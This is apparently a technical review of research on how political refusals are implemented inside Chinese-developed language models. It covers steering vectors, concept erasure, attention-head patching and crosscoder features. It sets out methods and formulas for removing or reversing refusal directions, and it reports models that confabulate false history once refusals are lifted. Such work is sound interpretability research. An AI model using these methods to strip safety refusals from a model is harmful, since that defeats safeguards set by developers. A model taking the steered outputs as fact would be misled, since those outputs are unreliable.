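Cyberey and Evans built what they call a refusal–compliance vector. They scored each prompt from −1 for full compliance to 1 for full refusal, based on the first 15 tokens of several sampled replies. Clear cases counted for more in the averages, and the average activation of the ambiguous prompts served as a reference point, m. Their steering formula first moves an activation to that reference point along v and then pushes it by a chosen amount:

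h′ = h − ((h − m) · v)v + λkv

Here k is the size of the component that corresponds to a full refusal, and λ usually lies between −1 and 1. At λ = 0, the average probability of refusal in their tests was around one half, as expected if the vector largely determines whether the model refuses or complies.

For eight models, they built these vectors from harmful and harmless requests, so the results are only indirect evidence about political subjects. In each model, they chose the layer where the component along the vector best matched the refusal scores. The chosen layers were 66% to 79% of the way through the models. They had ruled out roughly the last fifth of the layers in advance, so the best match might have been in a later layer.

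*Refusal Steering* applied a similar method to political questions in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. A judge model scored the replies, counting answers that repeated the official line as refusals. The direction correlated most strongly with these scores at layer 42, at 0.835. Alibaba's configuration gives the model 48 layers, so layer 42 is 88% of the way through. The researchers, at Multiverse Computing, conclude that refusal operates mainly in the upper layers.

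A correlation can't show which layers cause a refusal. The last layers prepare the words of the reply, so a refusal should be easiest to detect there even if the middle layers produced it.

The same study's interventions are better evidence that the direction affects refusal. A weak push along it at 16 layers lowered the share of 340 sensitive questions that the model refused from 92% to 24%. A stronger push at only four layers, with the direction computed as a plain difference of averages from a narrower set of questions, lowered it to 33%. Both interventions change too many layers to show where the model decides to refuse. The researchers also didn't measure whether the new answers were accurate, so the drop doesn't show how many facts the model recovered.

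Pushing the other way along the direction raised refusals on questions about world politics from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on general questions. When the researchers pushed hard enough to bring political refusals close to 100%, the model refused most general questions too. The direction is therefore enough to cause refusals, but it is only partly specific to politics.

### Erasing politics as a concept

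In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to erase the concept of politics from a model's representation of a prompt. They used LEACE, a method that changes the activations so that a linear classifier can no longer tell two sets of prompts apart. The two sets were 150 politically sensitive prompts and 150 prompts about cultural taboos.

After the erasure, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 15% of politically sensitive prompts, down from 63%, and the open model OLMo 7B refused 9%, down from 21%. Yadav and colleagues take Llama's larger drop as a sign that it is more sensitive to politics. But OLMo refused far fewer prompts to begin with, and the proportional drops are much closer, at 76% for Llama and 55% for OLMo.

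The refusal rate also leaves out irrelevant and nonsensical replies. If erasure damaged the model, some refusals could have turned into nonsense and no longer been counted. Such damage is plausible because Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, stopped producing usable output after the same procedure.

The study supports the idea that a model can refuse partly because it recognises a prompt as political. But it gives only one overall figure for each model, so it can't show at what depth that recognition takes effect.

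### Skipped reasoning in the distilled DeepSeek models

Distilled models other than DeepSeek-R1-70B also skip their reasoning on political subjects. Cyberey and Evans call this "thought suppression" and measured it in three smaller distilled models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning on 75% of 1,455 sensitive prompts and 2% of harmless ones.

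That model refused 32% of the sensitive prompts, and 97% of those refusals came without reasoning. It also refused 23% of a set of harmful requests, but skipped its reasoning in only about a fifth of those refusals. Skipping the reasoning therefore seems specific to the political restriction rather than to refusal in general. When the model skipped its reasoning on a sensitive prompt, it still answered more than half the time, often with something close to the government's position.

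The researchers then extracted a vector for thought suppression. Right after the marker that opens the reasoning, one token leads into ordinary reasoning and another leads the model to close the reasoning at once. The researchers scored each prompt by the difference between the two tokens' probabilities and used the scores to weight the activations. Steering against the resulting vector restored the reasoning.

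Steering also brought back some political facts. The unsteered model refused to say what happened in China on 4 June 1989. The steered model described demonstrations led by students and workers, which the government put down with tanks and other force. However, it also claimed that the protests began on 4 June, when they had been going on for weeks. When steered more strongly, the model claimed that Taiwan gained international recognition as an independent nation in 1971, the year it lost its seat at the United Nations. The first answer is evidence that the model retained knowledge of the protests, but both answers contain historical errors and are unreliable.

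Rager and colleagues tested whether skipping the reasoning causes the refusal. DeepSeek-R1-70B skips its reasoning in nearly all its refusals, but when the researchers forced it to skip reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

They also compared the scores of "Sorry" and "Okay" at the start of the answer. The gap was about 3.4 times as large without reasoning, and they take this as evidence that skipping reasoning makes refusal more likely. This follows only if "Sorry" scored higher than "Okay" with reasoning. If it scored lower, as one would expect on a harmless question, a larger gap (for example, −3.4 instead of −1) would make refusal less likely.

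The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different things on different prompts. Rager and colleagues showed that skipping the reasoning is not enough to make the model refuse a harmless question, but they didn't force it to skip the reasoning on political questions it would otherwise have answered. Cyberey and Evans changed the activations at every token of the reply, so their steering could have weakened the refusal directly as well as restoring the reasoning.

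In one of their examples, when someone asked for coded ways to mock Xi Jinping, moderate steering restored the reasoning, but the model still refused. For now, it makes more sense to treat skipped reasoning as another result of the restriction than as the cause of the refusal. A better test would leave the activations alone and force the model to reason on political questions where it normally skips reasoning, and to skip reasoning on those where it normally does it.

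Skipped reasoning is still useful for finding the depth of the decision. The first token after the opening marker determines whether the model reasons, so a tester can intervene at each layer and record the probability that it skips reasoning. This is much more precise than having a judge decide whether a long reply is evasive, but it doesn't show whether the facts have returned.

### Frank's layer sweep

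Frank reports that ablation worked best at layers 10 to 18 in all four models he tested. Earlier layers needed a stronger intervention, and later ones showed diminishing returns. He infers that the middle layers determine the kind of response, which is already fixed by the time the late layers are reached.

His ablation formula includes a strength, α:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

A strength of 1 removes the component exactly. In the Qwen3-8B sweep, Frank used strengths of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20, all of which reverse it. In the three-number example, where the component was 4, a strength of 2 turns it into −4 and a strength of 8 turns it into −28. Reversing the component steers the model by an amount that depends on the question. The sweep can still show at which layers the model responds to a reversed signal, but not what happens when the signal is absent.

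The most detailed figures come from a repeat of the Qwen3-8B test, in which Frank used separate questions to choose the strength and to evaluate the result. For each layer, he looked for the smallest strength that stopped the model from refusing two questions about Tiananmen. It was 8 at layer 6, 5 at layer 9, and 2, the lowest he tried, at layers 12, 15, 18 and 24.

These figures support the first half of his depth curve, since the early layers did need a stronger intervention, but they show no decline by layer 24. They also come from only two questions. The ten evaluation questions can't confirm the result, because the model answered all ten before any intervention. At layers 6 and 24, the intervention made it refuse one of them.

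The depth curve may also apply only to Tiananmen. A direction extracted from Tiananmen questions reduced refusals on that subject from about 100% to zero. At layer 12, a direction extracted from eight subjects together reduced refusals on a broader set of 72 questions only from 24% to about 18%. Different subjects may have partly different directions, in which case each would need its own curve.

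Layer numbers mean little without the total number of layers. Frank lists Qwen3-8B with 40 layers, but Alibaba's configuration gives it 36, which fits its 1,152 attention heads at 32 per layer. The error matters most near the output. For example, layer 34 is 85% of the way through a 40-layer model but 94% through a 36-layer one.

| Study | Model | Layers reported | Layers in model | Depth | Basis |
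|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | Qwen3-8B | 10–18 | 36 | 28–50% | Effect of intervening |
| Frank | GLM-4-9B | 10–18 | 40 | 25–45% | Effect of intervening |
| Frank | DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 10–18 | 28 | 36–64% | Effect of intervening |
| Frank | Phi-4-mini | 10–18 | 32 | 31–56% | Effect of intervening |
| Cyberey and Evans | Qwen2.5-7B | 21 | 28 | 75% | Match with refusal scores |
| *Refusal Steering* | Qwen3-Next-80B | 42 | 48 | 88% | Match with refusal scores |

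Frank places the window at roughly 40% to 65% of a model's depth, but that range is close only for the DeepSeek model. In the other three models, the window begins about a quarter to a third of the way in.

The table also shows why the studies seem to disagree about depth. Intervention studies place the decision in the first half or the middle of the network, while correlational studies place it in the last third. Both results would be expected if the middle layers select a response and later layers turn it into text. But the studies used different models and different directions, so testing this explanation requires measuring both intervention effects and correlations in the same model.

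### Did three of the four models simply answer?

Frank says that removing the political direction from GLM-4-9B, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini makes them simply answer the question, but his results show a much smaller change. The counts below come from converting his percentages, and each column covers 32 answers from the three models combined.

| Content of the answer | No intervention | Political direction ablated | Direction for refusing harmful requests ablated |
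|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive in the Party's favour | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented or misplaced facts | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The number of accurate answers rose by two, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 32. The total including partly factual answers rose from 20 to 24 with the political direction ablated, and to 25 with the other direction ablated. So these results don't show that removing the political direction in particular brought the facts back.

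These models had few refusals to remove. Frank measured refusals on a larger set of prompts and recorded the largest change that any control direction produced at any layer.

| Model | Prompts | Refusals before intervention | Largest change from a control direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 6 | 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 48 | 5 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 48 | 2 | 2 |

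Frank reports that ablating the political direction eliminated refusals in every model. DeepSeek-R1 had only two refusals to eliminate, and a control direction also changed the count by two. In Phi-4-mini, a control direction changed the count by more than the total number of refusals, so it must have added some. Only Qwen3-8B has enough refusals, and small enough control effects, to make the comparison convincing. It is also the model in which the ablation replaced refusals with falsehoods.

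Nearly half of the three models' answers were accurate without any intervention, so the models clearly knew those facts. But the results don't show that intervening removed a restriction.

Running the same test in Chinese would have given the intervention more to change, because the DeepSeek model's Chinese answers mostly followed the official line and none was accurate. If ablating the model's political direction at some depth produced specific, correct answers in Chinese, that would be strong evidence that the direction controls the restriction.

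### What a depth curve can prove

If a better experiment confirms that intervening works in the middle layers and fails near the end, the obvious explanation for the late failure is that the response is determined before the last layers. Those layers would then produce the refusal without still depending on the signal that the tester removes.

The signal may also have spread to other directions. For example, a late gate might block the answer whenever the sensitivity signals reaching it add up to more than 5. If one direction carries a signal of 6 at layer 12, removing it there leaves nothing to set off the gate. By layer 24, other components have copied the signal into two more directions, each with a value of 6, so removing the original leaves 12 and the gate still blocks the answer. The model's depth curve then looks like mid-depth routing even though the gate is late.

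To check for copies of the signal, the tester can remove several directions at once, at every layer from 24 onwards and at every token of the question. If the tester changes only the last token, attention heads in later layers can still read the signal from earlier ones. If the broader removal restores the facts, the restriction could still be reversed at layer 24. If it fails, the tester should add the direction to neutral questions at layer 24, with a change of the same size. New refusals would show that the layer can still influence the response, which makes it less likely that the removal failed because it was too weak or too late.

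Success in the middle layers is just as easy to misinterpret, because it shows where a tester can change the signal but not where the model stores the facts. Suppose reversing the direction at layer 15 makes a model name the organisers of a strike. The names may come from MLP blocks at layer 22, which the restriction had kept from contributing. Or the model may have retrieved the names by layer 10 and carried them forward without using them. The depth curve would be the same in both cases.

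The depth results described here all count refusals or match activations to refusal scores. A tester should also plot the number of specific, correct facts in the answers against intervention depth, because an intervention can stop refusals without restoring the facts. If intervening at either layer 15 or layer 30 stops refusals, but only intervening at layer 15 restores the facts, the model probably didn't finish retrieving them once the refusal was triggered. That would be evidence against late gating.

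## Tracing the components that carry out the restriction

A depth curve narrows the search only to a band of layers. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the political direction reportedly worked best in layers 10 to 18, which contain 288 attention heads and nine MLP blocks. Direct logit attribution, patching and knockout can help show which of these components contribute to the restriction.

### Attribution, patching and knockout

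Direct logit attribution relies on the fact that a word's score is a sum with one term for each component. The tester takes the vector that a head added to the residual stream at the last token of the question and computes:

attribution = head's output · (U(refusal word) − U(answer word))

As before, U is each word's column in the final matrix. A result of 2 means that the head directly raised the refusal word's score by 2 points relative to the answer word's. Attribution describes a single run and changes nothing in it, so it can't show what would have happened without the head.

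In patching, the tester runs the model on two matched questions, one restricted and one not, and saves a head's output on the unrestricted question. The tester then reruns the restricted question, replacing the head's output with the saved one. All later layers recalculate, so the result includes any effect the head has through other components.

In a knockout, the tester sets the head's output to zero. If the tester then repeats the attribution for later heads, any change shows that they depend on the zeroed head. A knockout is cruder than a patch because it removes everything the head does, including work the model needs for both questions.

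A hypothetical model shows how the methods can disagree. Head A, in layer 15, writes a signal into the residual stream when the subject is sensitive, and its output also directly raises the logit of "Sorry" by 0.1. Heads B, C and D, in the last layers, each raise that logit by 2 if the signal is present and do nothing otherwise.

| Head | Attribution to "Sorry" | Drop in "Sorry" after patching the head |
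|---|---|---|
| A (layer 15) | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| B (layer 31) | 2 | 2 |
| C (layer 32) | 2 | 2 |
| D (layer 33) | 2 | 2 |

Attribution ranks A last, although the whole refusal depends on it. A tester who used only attribution would wrongly conclude that the answer is gated late, by heads near the output. Testers can easily make the same mistake with real models, because the last layers strongly affect which words a model produces.

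Patching a single head can also understate how much its signal matters. Suppose the model has a second head like A, and either one's signal is enough to set off B, C and D. Patching only one lowers "Sorry" by just 0.1, because the other still supplies the signal. The tester would have to patch both to see the signal's full effect.

### A trigger in the middle of Qwen3-8B

Frank applied these methods to Qwen3-8B in *How Alignment Routes* (first version April 2026). The main tests used 120 pairs of questions on 15 subjects. One pair consists of a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and a question about what happened at the Berlin Wall that year.

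The paper labels heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so L17.H17 is in the eighteenth of the model's 36 layers. In a first screen with 24 pairs, the head with the highest attribution was L35.H25, in the last layer. L17.H17 ranked 149th of 1,152, and with all 120 pairs it fell to 292nd. Its rank stayed between 277th and 314th under four slightly different definitions of the refusal and answer words, so the low rank isn't due to the particular words chosen.

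Frank then reversed the political direction in the output of candidate heads, using a formula with a strength of 5. This had the largest effects in heads from layers 22 and 23, with L22.H7 ranked first and L17.H17 sixth. Frank used the ten highest-ranked heads in the patching test.

That test doesn't count refusals. The model first writes a short answer to the unrestricted question, and the test then measures how unlikely that same text is after each question in the pair. The measure, called L here, is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of the text, so a higher L means a less likely text. The text is normally less likely after the sensitive question, and the difference is the gap:

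gap = L(after sensitive question) − L(after control question)

A head's "necessity" is the share of the gap that closes when the run on the sensitive question uses the head's output from the control question. Its "sufficiency" comes from the opposite patch and is how much less likely the text becomes after the control question when that run uses the head's output from the sensitive question, also as a share of the gap. If L is 5 after the sensitive question and 1 after the control, the gap is 4, and a patch that lowers the 5 to 4.96 gives a necessity of 1%.

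L17.H17 had a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%, the strongest combination among the ten heads. Frank calls it a gate because its output affects the result in both directions. Heads with necessity but little sufficiency may be the later "amplifiers".

The knockout supports this order. Removing L17.H17 reduced the refusal attribution of five of the six later heads tested, all of them in layers 22 and 23. On sensitive questions, L17.H17 mostly attends to the sensitive word, while on control questions it attends to punctuation. The later heads mostly attend to formatting and position tokens, as they would if they were passing on a signal that another component had already written.

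### How much weight the small effects can bear

The patching result is unlikely to be noise. Frank randomly reversed the signs of the effects in each pair 10,000 times, and no reversal produced a combined score as high as L17.H17's. This shows that the effect is consistent across questions, but it is small. Patching the head closes about one ninetieth of the gap, and the opposite patch opens about one three-hundredth of it.

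The knockout effects are small too. The largest drop was 0.028 points, in L22.H7, and one head, L22.H6, rose by 0.018. The six changes add up to a drop of about 0.04 points, which would reduce the odds of a refusal word against the answer word by about 4%. These six heads are only part of the network, so the total effect of removing L17.H17 could be larger or smaller.

Removing other heads also weakens later ones. In a check on 20 pairs, knocking out L17.H17 reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5% on average. Knocking out ten random heads at similar depths reduced them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. L17.H17 therefore has an unusually large effect, but knocking out an arbitrary head would produce more than a third of it on average.

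The search may also have missed a stronger trigger, because Frank patched only ten of the 1,152 heads and chose them partly by attribution, which is known to miss triggers. Patching every head would take more computing time but would avoid relying on attribution.

A more basic problem is that the gap is measured using the start of an answer about the Berlin Wall. Even a model with no restriction would be unlikely to answer a question about Tiananmen that way, so part of the gap reflects the change of subject. L17.H17 attends to the sensitive word, so replacing its output may remove some information about Tiananmen. The effect is about 1%, small enough that this loss of information could explain all of it.

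The head's behaviour on control questions counts somewhat against this explanation. If the head carried information about any subject, it should attend to "Berlin Wall" as it does to "Tiananmen", but it attends to punctuation instead. A direct test would use pairs in which neither question is restricted, such as the Berlin Wall and the Prague Spring. If patching L17.H17 had the same effect there, the head would be carrying the subject rather than triggering a refusal. An even better test would measure whether the patch makes the model more likely to answer correctly about Tiananmen.

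Most of the questions don't lead to refusals. At the normal settings, automated judges counted nine refusals in 120 answers, eight of them about Tiananmen. That count may be too low, since two people read the model's answers in a separate run, and one marked 22 of 120 as refusals and the other 44. By any of these counts, the average effect comes mainly from questions that the model answered in some form. The circuit is better described as making an ordinary answer less likely on sensitive subjects, and it may or may not cause the Tiananmen refusals.

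Frank also did not test whether removing L17.H17 changes what Qwen3-8B writes. The closest test used harmful requests on Phi-4-mini, where a similar analysis had identified a gate in layer 13. Human labellers found that the model refused all 33 requests without an intervention, 32 when the intervention targeted only the gate, and 8 when it covered ten heads in several layers. A group of heads clearly controls refusals in that model, but the gate's own effect on the output is too small to detect in 33 answers.

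### Why Frank's gate is not late gating

The order of these steps fits mid-depth routing rather than late gating, even though L17.H17 is called a "gate". The head is only 47% of the way through the network. According to Frank, the signal that a question is sensitive forms just before it, in layers 15 and 16, and the amplifiers follow in layers 22 and 23. In a logit lens reading, refusal words first appear at layer 24, for 7% of the prompts, and reach 17% in the last two layers.

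However, the circuit doesn't show whether the facts had been retrieved by layer 17 or at any other point. The attribution formula compares refusal words with the first word of the answer to the control question. It has no term for a correct fact about Tiananmen, so it would miss a component that lowered only that fact's score. To look for such a component, a tester could calculate separate attributions for each head to the refusal word, the correct fact and wrong alternatives. If gating happens late, a component near the end should either lower the correct fact's score more than those of its alternatives or raise the refusal word's score after the fact has reached the top.

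L35.H25 could still be part of a late gate. Its high attribution shows that it contributes directly to refusal, but not whether it blocks a finished answer or writes out a response selected earlier. Cancelling the outputs of L35.H25 and similar late heads, then counting the facts in the new answers, would help distinguish these possibilities.

Frank also screened larger models, and in those the selected heads are much closer to the output.

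| Model family | Smaller model | Depth of selected head | Larger model | Depth of selected head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2B | 50% | 9B | 90% |
| Phi-4 | 3.8B | 33% | 14B | 79% |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 47% | 32B | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 89% | 72B | 99% |

This looks like a move towards late gating as models grow, but the pattern may come from how the candidate heads were chosen. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, the attribution screen selected a head in layer 77 with a necessity of 1.3%. A different screen selected a head in layer 26 with a larger necessity of 2.0%.

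The selection rule for the larger models also doesn't require a head to show any sufficiency, and Frank ran no knockouts on them. By the paper's definitions, the late heads in these models are candidates for a part in the restriction, not confirmed gates. A tester would need to repeat the patching at all depths before concluding that a large model's restriction acts in the late layers.

### The Qwen3.5-9B study

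A study of Qwen3.5-9B, a newer Alibaba model, also points to the middle layers, but mainly to their MLP blocks. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)* (s314, May 2026) reports that MLP blocks in layers 11 to 20 write three directions that control the model's political answers. Steering along these directions in those layers changed most answers. A patch in the late layers changed about 27% of answers, and removing selected late heads or neurons changed almost none.

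This is an unreviewed, AI-assisted blog study that doesn't appear to have been independently replicated, so its results deserve less confidence than those of a replicated experiment. When s314 posted it on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one reader called the text "clearly written by an LLM" and another complained of "word soup", but these complaints are about the prose and don't show that the measurements are wrong.

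If the measurements are right, they are evidence against a late gate consisting of the heads or neurons that s314 removed, but weaker evidence against late gating in general. A gate spread over dozens of late components could keep working after the loss of a few, as with head A and its duplicate in the invented model. A stronger test would remove the contributions of whole late layers along the refusal direction and check whether correct facts appear.

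The contrast between 27% and "most" is also less direct because steering and patching are different interventions. Steering can push activations well beyond their normal range in several layers at once. A patch uses an activation the model produced itself, so it usually makes a smaller change. To compare depths fairly, a tester would apply the same patch to the same tokens at each layer and count the changed answers.

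The late patch still changed 27% of the answers, so the response was not completely fixed by then. Some answers may still be open to change near the end, or the patch may alter the wording enough to send the rest of the answer in another direction. The change itself matters less here than whether the new answers contained facts that the originals withheld.

### One attention head or many MLP blocks?

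Frank names an attention head as the trigger, while s314 attributes the main effect to MLP blocks. The two accounts may disagree less than this suggests, because MLP blocks also play a large role in the measurements on Qwen3-8B. They supply about 23% of the direct attribution across the 120 pairs and about 61% on questions about a single topic.

Frank also patched and removed MLP blocks, measuring the change along the political direction. Patching the strongest MLP layers produced effects of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for attention head L17.H17. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the head, because an MLP block is much bigger than any one of the 32 heads in a Qwen3-8B layer. Even so, searching only attention heads leaves out a large part of the computation.

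Both findings could be true of the same network. MLP blocks at the word "Tiananmen" could detect the subject and add a signal at that position. An attention head would then have to move the signal to the end of the question, where the reply starts, and MLP blocks there could strengthen it. If so, attribution, patching and knockout would each find both heads and MLPs, in proportions that depend on which tokens the tester changed.

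The models may also differ. Qwen3-8B refuses some sensitive questions, while Qwen3.5-9B gives the official line instead. In Frank's small screen of 24 pairs, the attribution of the top head fell sharply in Qwen3.5. This doesn't show that attention became less important, because the formula measures a push towards refusal words, which a model that gives the official line rarely uses. For such a model, a tester should replace "Sorry" in the formula with the first word at which the official and documented accounts differ.

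The evidence favours a signal carried by many components over a single trigger. The ten-head result in Phi-4-mini and the range of layers in the Qwen3.5-9B study both support this, and an effect of 1.13% is too small to support the idea that one head decides the response. Frank doesn't claim that it does, and describes a localised trigger within a distributed cascade. A tester who removes one head and sees no change therefore learns almost nothing about whether the facts are in the model.

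### Features found by comparing two models

Attribution and patching both start with questions that the tester already considers sensitive. A crosscoder can find differences between two models without such a list. It is a small network trained to describe the activations of both models as sums of features, with only a few features active at a time:

activation in model A ≈ sum of (strength of feature × its direction in A)

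activation in model B ≈ sum of (strength of feature × its direction in B)

The strengths are the same in both sums, but the directions differ. A feature that has a direction in A and none in B is exclusive to A. Ordinary crosscoders rarely find such features, because training rewards features that help describe both models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore set aside some features that could describe only A and others that could describe only B.

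The researchers compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers on a mix of web pages and chat conversations. They reserved 5% of the 131,072 features for differences between the models. An AI system then described the features, and the researchers used these descriptions to choose which ones to test.

One of the features exclusive to Qwen corresponded to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Increasing the feature produced propaganda, and decreasing it produced a more truthful answer. Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the steering on 30 prompts and had Claude 4.1 Opus rate the answers. Alignment with the Party's narratives rose and fell with the feature in Qwen, but a translated version of the feature had almost no effect in Llama.

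The broad Party feature still appeared when the researchers retrained the crosscoder from each of three random starting points, and when they reserved only 1% or 3% of the features. Narrower features, such as those for Taiwan's sovereignty and Hong Kong's political status, appeared less consistently. Llama's counterpart, a feature for American exceptionalism, was also missing from some runs.

A single feature can produce either propaganda or a franker answer, which fits mid-depth routing. The feature also covers official-line answers, which a formula based on refusal words would miss. But the crosscoder covered only middle-layer activations, so it could not have found a late gate. The claim that answers became "more truthful" rests on examples, because the judge rated political alignment and coherence, not the number of correct facts.

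A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found a similar Party feature in the DeepSeek model. That model is a distilled version built on Qwen3-8B's base model, so it may share the feature with Qwen3-8B because they share most of their pretraining. This makes the result a weaker replication than a match between independently trained models would be.

In the same comparison, GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Decreasing this feature stopped the refusals, but the model then usually invented the text instead of reciting it. Being able to turn off a refusal is therefore not evidence that the model contains the material it refused to provide.

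A feature found only in Qwen is not necessarily a trained restriction either. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether it came from explicit training or from the training text. Comparing Qwen's base and chat models would address this directly, but they had trouble separating the features in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models.

A simpler check, which doesn't require training another crosscoder, is to take the Party feature's direction from the chat model and measure it in the base model at the same layer, on the same unfinished documents. Patching individual heads and MLP blocks in the chat model would then show which of them write the feature. In Qwen3-8B, this would test whether L17.H17 contributes to official-line answers as well as to refusals, and how its contribution compares with that of the surrounding MLP blocks.

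## When lifting the restriction produces false answers

When Frank ablated the political direction in Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing but wrote about the wrong events. It described the attack on Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and the Battle of Waterloo instead of the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation in the 1950s to criticise the Party. The model may never have had the facts, but the result is hard to interpret because at least three other explanations would also produce false answers.

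### What the 96 answers contained

Frank sorted 96 answers that the model gave with its political direction ablated and, for comparison, 48 that it gave with its direction for refusing harmful requests ablated. The counts below are converted from his percentages.

| Content of the answer | Political direction ablated | Direction for refusing harmful requests ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 37 (39%) | 0 |
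| Wrong date | 19 (20%) | 3 (6%) |
| Generic text that lost the topic | 13 (14%) | 1 (2%) |
| Garbled | 18 (19%) | 7 (15%) |
| Refusal | 0 | 17 (35%) |
| Evasive in the Party's favour | 1 (1%) | 11 (23%) |
| Partly factual | 0 | 6 (13%) |
| Accurate | 1 (1%) | 0 |
| No category given | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 96 | 48 |

The paper's text gives a confabulation rate of 72% and describes these answers as containing a wrong event or a wrong date. Those two categories make up only 56 answers, or 58%. The 72% fits if it also includes the 13 answers that lost the topic, for a total of 69. An answer that drifts into generalities isn't necessarily false, so 58% is the better figure for false history, though only one answer was accurate by either count.

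The table doesn't include answers without an intervention, so some of the errors may be ones that Qwen3-8B would have made anyway, though confusing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor is very unlikely to be one of them.

### Four explanations

The model may no longer have the facts, so when it can't refuse, it guesses. If this is right, the guesses should appear at every strength of intervention and with every other method of recovery. This explanation fits the wrong dates well, but not the wrong events. A question about Tiananmen Square contains the name of the square, so even a model that had never learned what happened there would be more likely to invent a plausible Chinese protest than to describe an attack on a naval base in Hawaii.

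Frank's own explanation is that the direction encodes both the subject's identity and the restriction. Deleting the signal for "this is about Tiananmen" would also delete the information that the event took place in China, in 1989, and involved student protests. If so, the model should lose information about the subject even when the intervention removes the direction exactly, and it should also fail on harmless questions about the same event.

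The intervention may have been too strong. If so, a weaker version should produce correct answers, and errors should increase with strength. At the same strength, the intervention should also make answers about unrestricted subjects worse.

Finally, the model may have switched from one trained response to another. Post-training can teach a model to deny an event as well as to refuse to discuss it, so a model that stops refusing may start denying. If this were the cause, the false answers would support the official account, for example by claiming that nothing happened. But bringing up Pearl Harbor in an answer about Tiananmen doesn't support that account, and only one of the 96 answers was evasive in the Party's favour. This explanation therefore accounts for little of what Qwen3-8B did, although it may apply to other models.

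### The arithmetic of over-ablation

In Frank's ablation formula, h′ = h − α(h · v)v, the component along the direction starts at s = h · v. After the intervention it is:

h′ · v = s − αs = (1 − α)s

A strength of 8 therefore leaves −7s, which is seven times the original size and points the other way.

Large strengths also weaken everything else in the residual stream. Models like Qwen3 rescale the stream to a standard size before it enters each attention or MLP block, so when one component grows, the others shrink. The last column of the table shows how much of the remaining content a block would receive if the political component started at 10% of the activation's length, a figure chosen only for illustration.

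| Strength α | Component left along the direction | Other content after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | about 100% |
| 2 | −1 × original | 100% |
| 5 | −4 × original | 93% |
| 8 | −7 × original | 82% |
| 12 | −11 × original | 67% |
| 20 | −19 × original | 47% |

At a strength of 20, the signals for the country, the year and the kind of event would all reach the next block at less than half their usual size, even if the direction were unrelated to them. An intervention that is too strong can therefore make a model lose track of what the question is about, even when the model represents the subject and the restriction separately.

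Every strength in Frank's sweep was 2 or more, so the 96 answers show what the model writes when the signal is reversed, not when it is absent.

The published counts combine answers from across the sweep, so they don't show which strengths produced the inventions. Frank writes that most refusals persist at a strength of 2, that they are gone by 8, and that the text loses coherence at 20. None of the 96 answers is a refusal, which suggests that most came from strengths above 2.

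His repeat of the test with separate questions suggests the opposite, since a strength of 2 was enough from layer 12 onwards. But the repeat can't show what caused the false answers. He didn't try a strength of 1 in it, and he counted only refusals, so an answer about Pearl Harbor would have registered as a success.

### Why the wrong event might be a foreign one

The best evidence for Frank's explanation is the comparison with the direction for refusing harmful requests. Ablating that direction garbled 15% of answers, close to the 19% for the political direction, so it too seems to have disturbed the model considerably. Yet it never produced a wrong event, while ablating the political direction did so 37 times, a difference that excess strength alone doesn't explain.

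The comparison would be stronger if Frank had matched the size of the two changes. The two directions are almost at right angles in Qwen3-8B, with a cosine of at most 0.06, so a political question may have a large component along one and a small component along the other. If the components are 4 and 1, a strength of 8 moves the activation by 32 along the first direction and by 8 along the other. The second direction gave the gentler result, and Frank calls ablating it effective against the political restriction, but 28 of the 48 answers were still refusals or evasions, and none was fully accurate.

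The political direction probably represents the subject of the political questions, because Frank's control questions had nothing to do with the Chinese Communist Party. A direction extracted only from Tiananmen questions, like the one that stopped refusals on that subject, would be even more specific to the event.

Reversing such a direction pushes the activation towards the controls and then far past them. With the signal for China reversed, the model might well answer a question about a famous event by describing a famous event somewhere else. This would explain why the replacements were Pearl Harbor and Waterloo. It combines two of the explanations, since the direction would encode the subject and the strength would make the model identify the wrong event instead of just failing to identify the right one. Nobody has tested this. If it is right, a strength of 1 should give vague answers,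 and foreign battles should appear only at higher strengths.

To remove any overlap between the political direction and other abilities, Frank took eight prompts for each of five abilities (mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety), computed two vectors for each ability, and subtracted the part of the political direction that these ten vectors could reproduce. Qwen3-8B still confabulated, which rules out an accidental overlap with an ability such as mathematics as the cause. Frank did not do the same for historical content. That would mean adding vectors from harmless questions about modern Chinese history to the ten before the subtraction.

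### Correct answers from the same model

In a later experiment on Qwen3-8B, Frank got a very different result. He subtracted a growing multiple of a fixed vector at the layer where the model detects a sensitive subject, rather than ablating. Answers about Tiananmen went from refusal to evasion, then to factual accounts. The model refused all eight questions at the start and none once the multiple reached 35.

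This is strong evidence that the model still has the facts, because the vector contains no account of 1989 for it to repeat. Six of the 48 answers in the earlier comparison were also partly factual, and Casademunt and colleagues recovered most of a long list of facts from the larger Qwen3-32B. But three AI models sorted the later answers by majority vote, and the sequence Frank reports has no stage for invented history, so a judge might accept a fluent account with the wrong year as factual.

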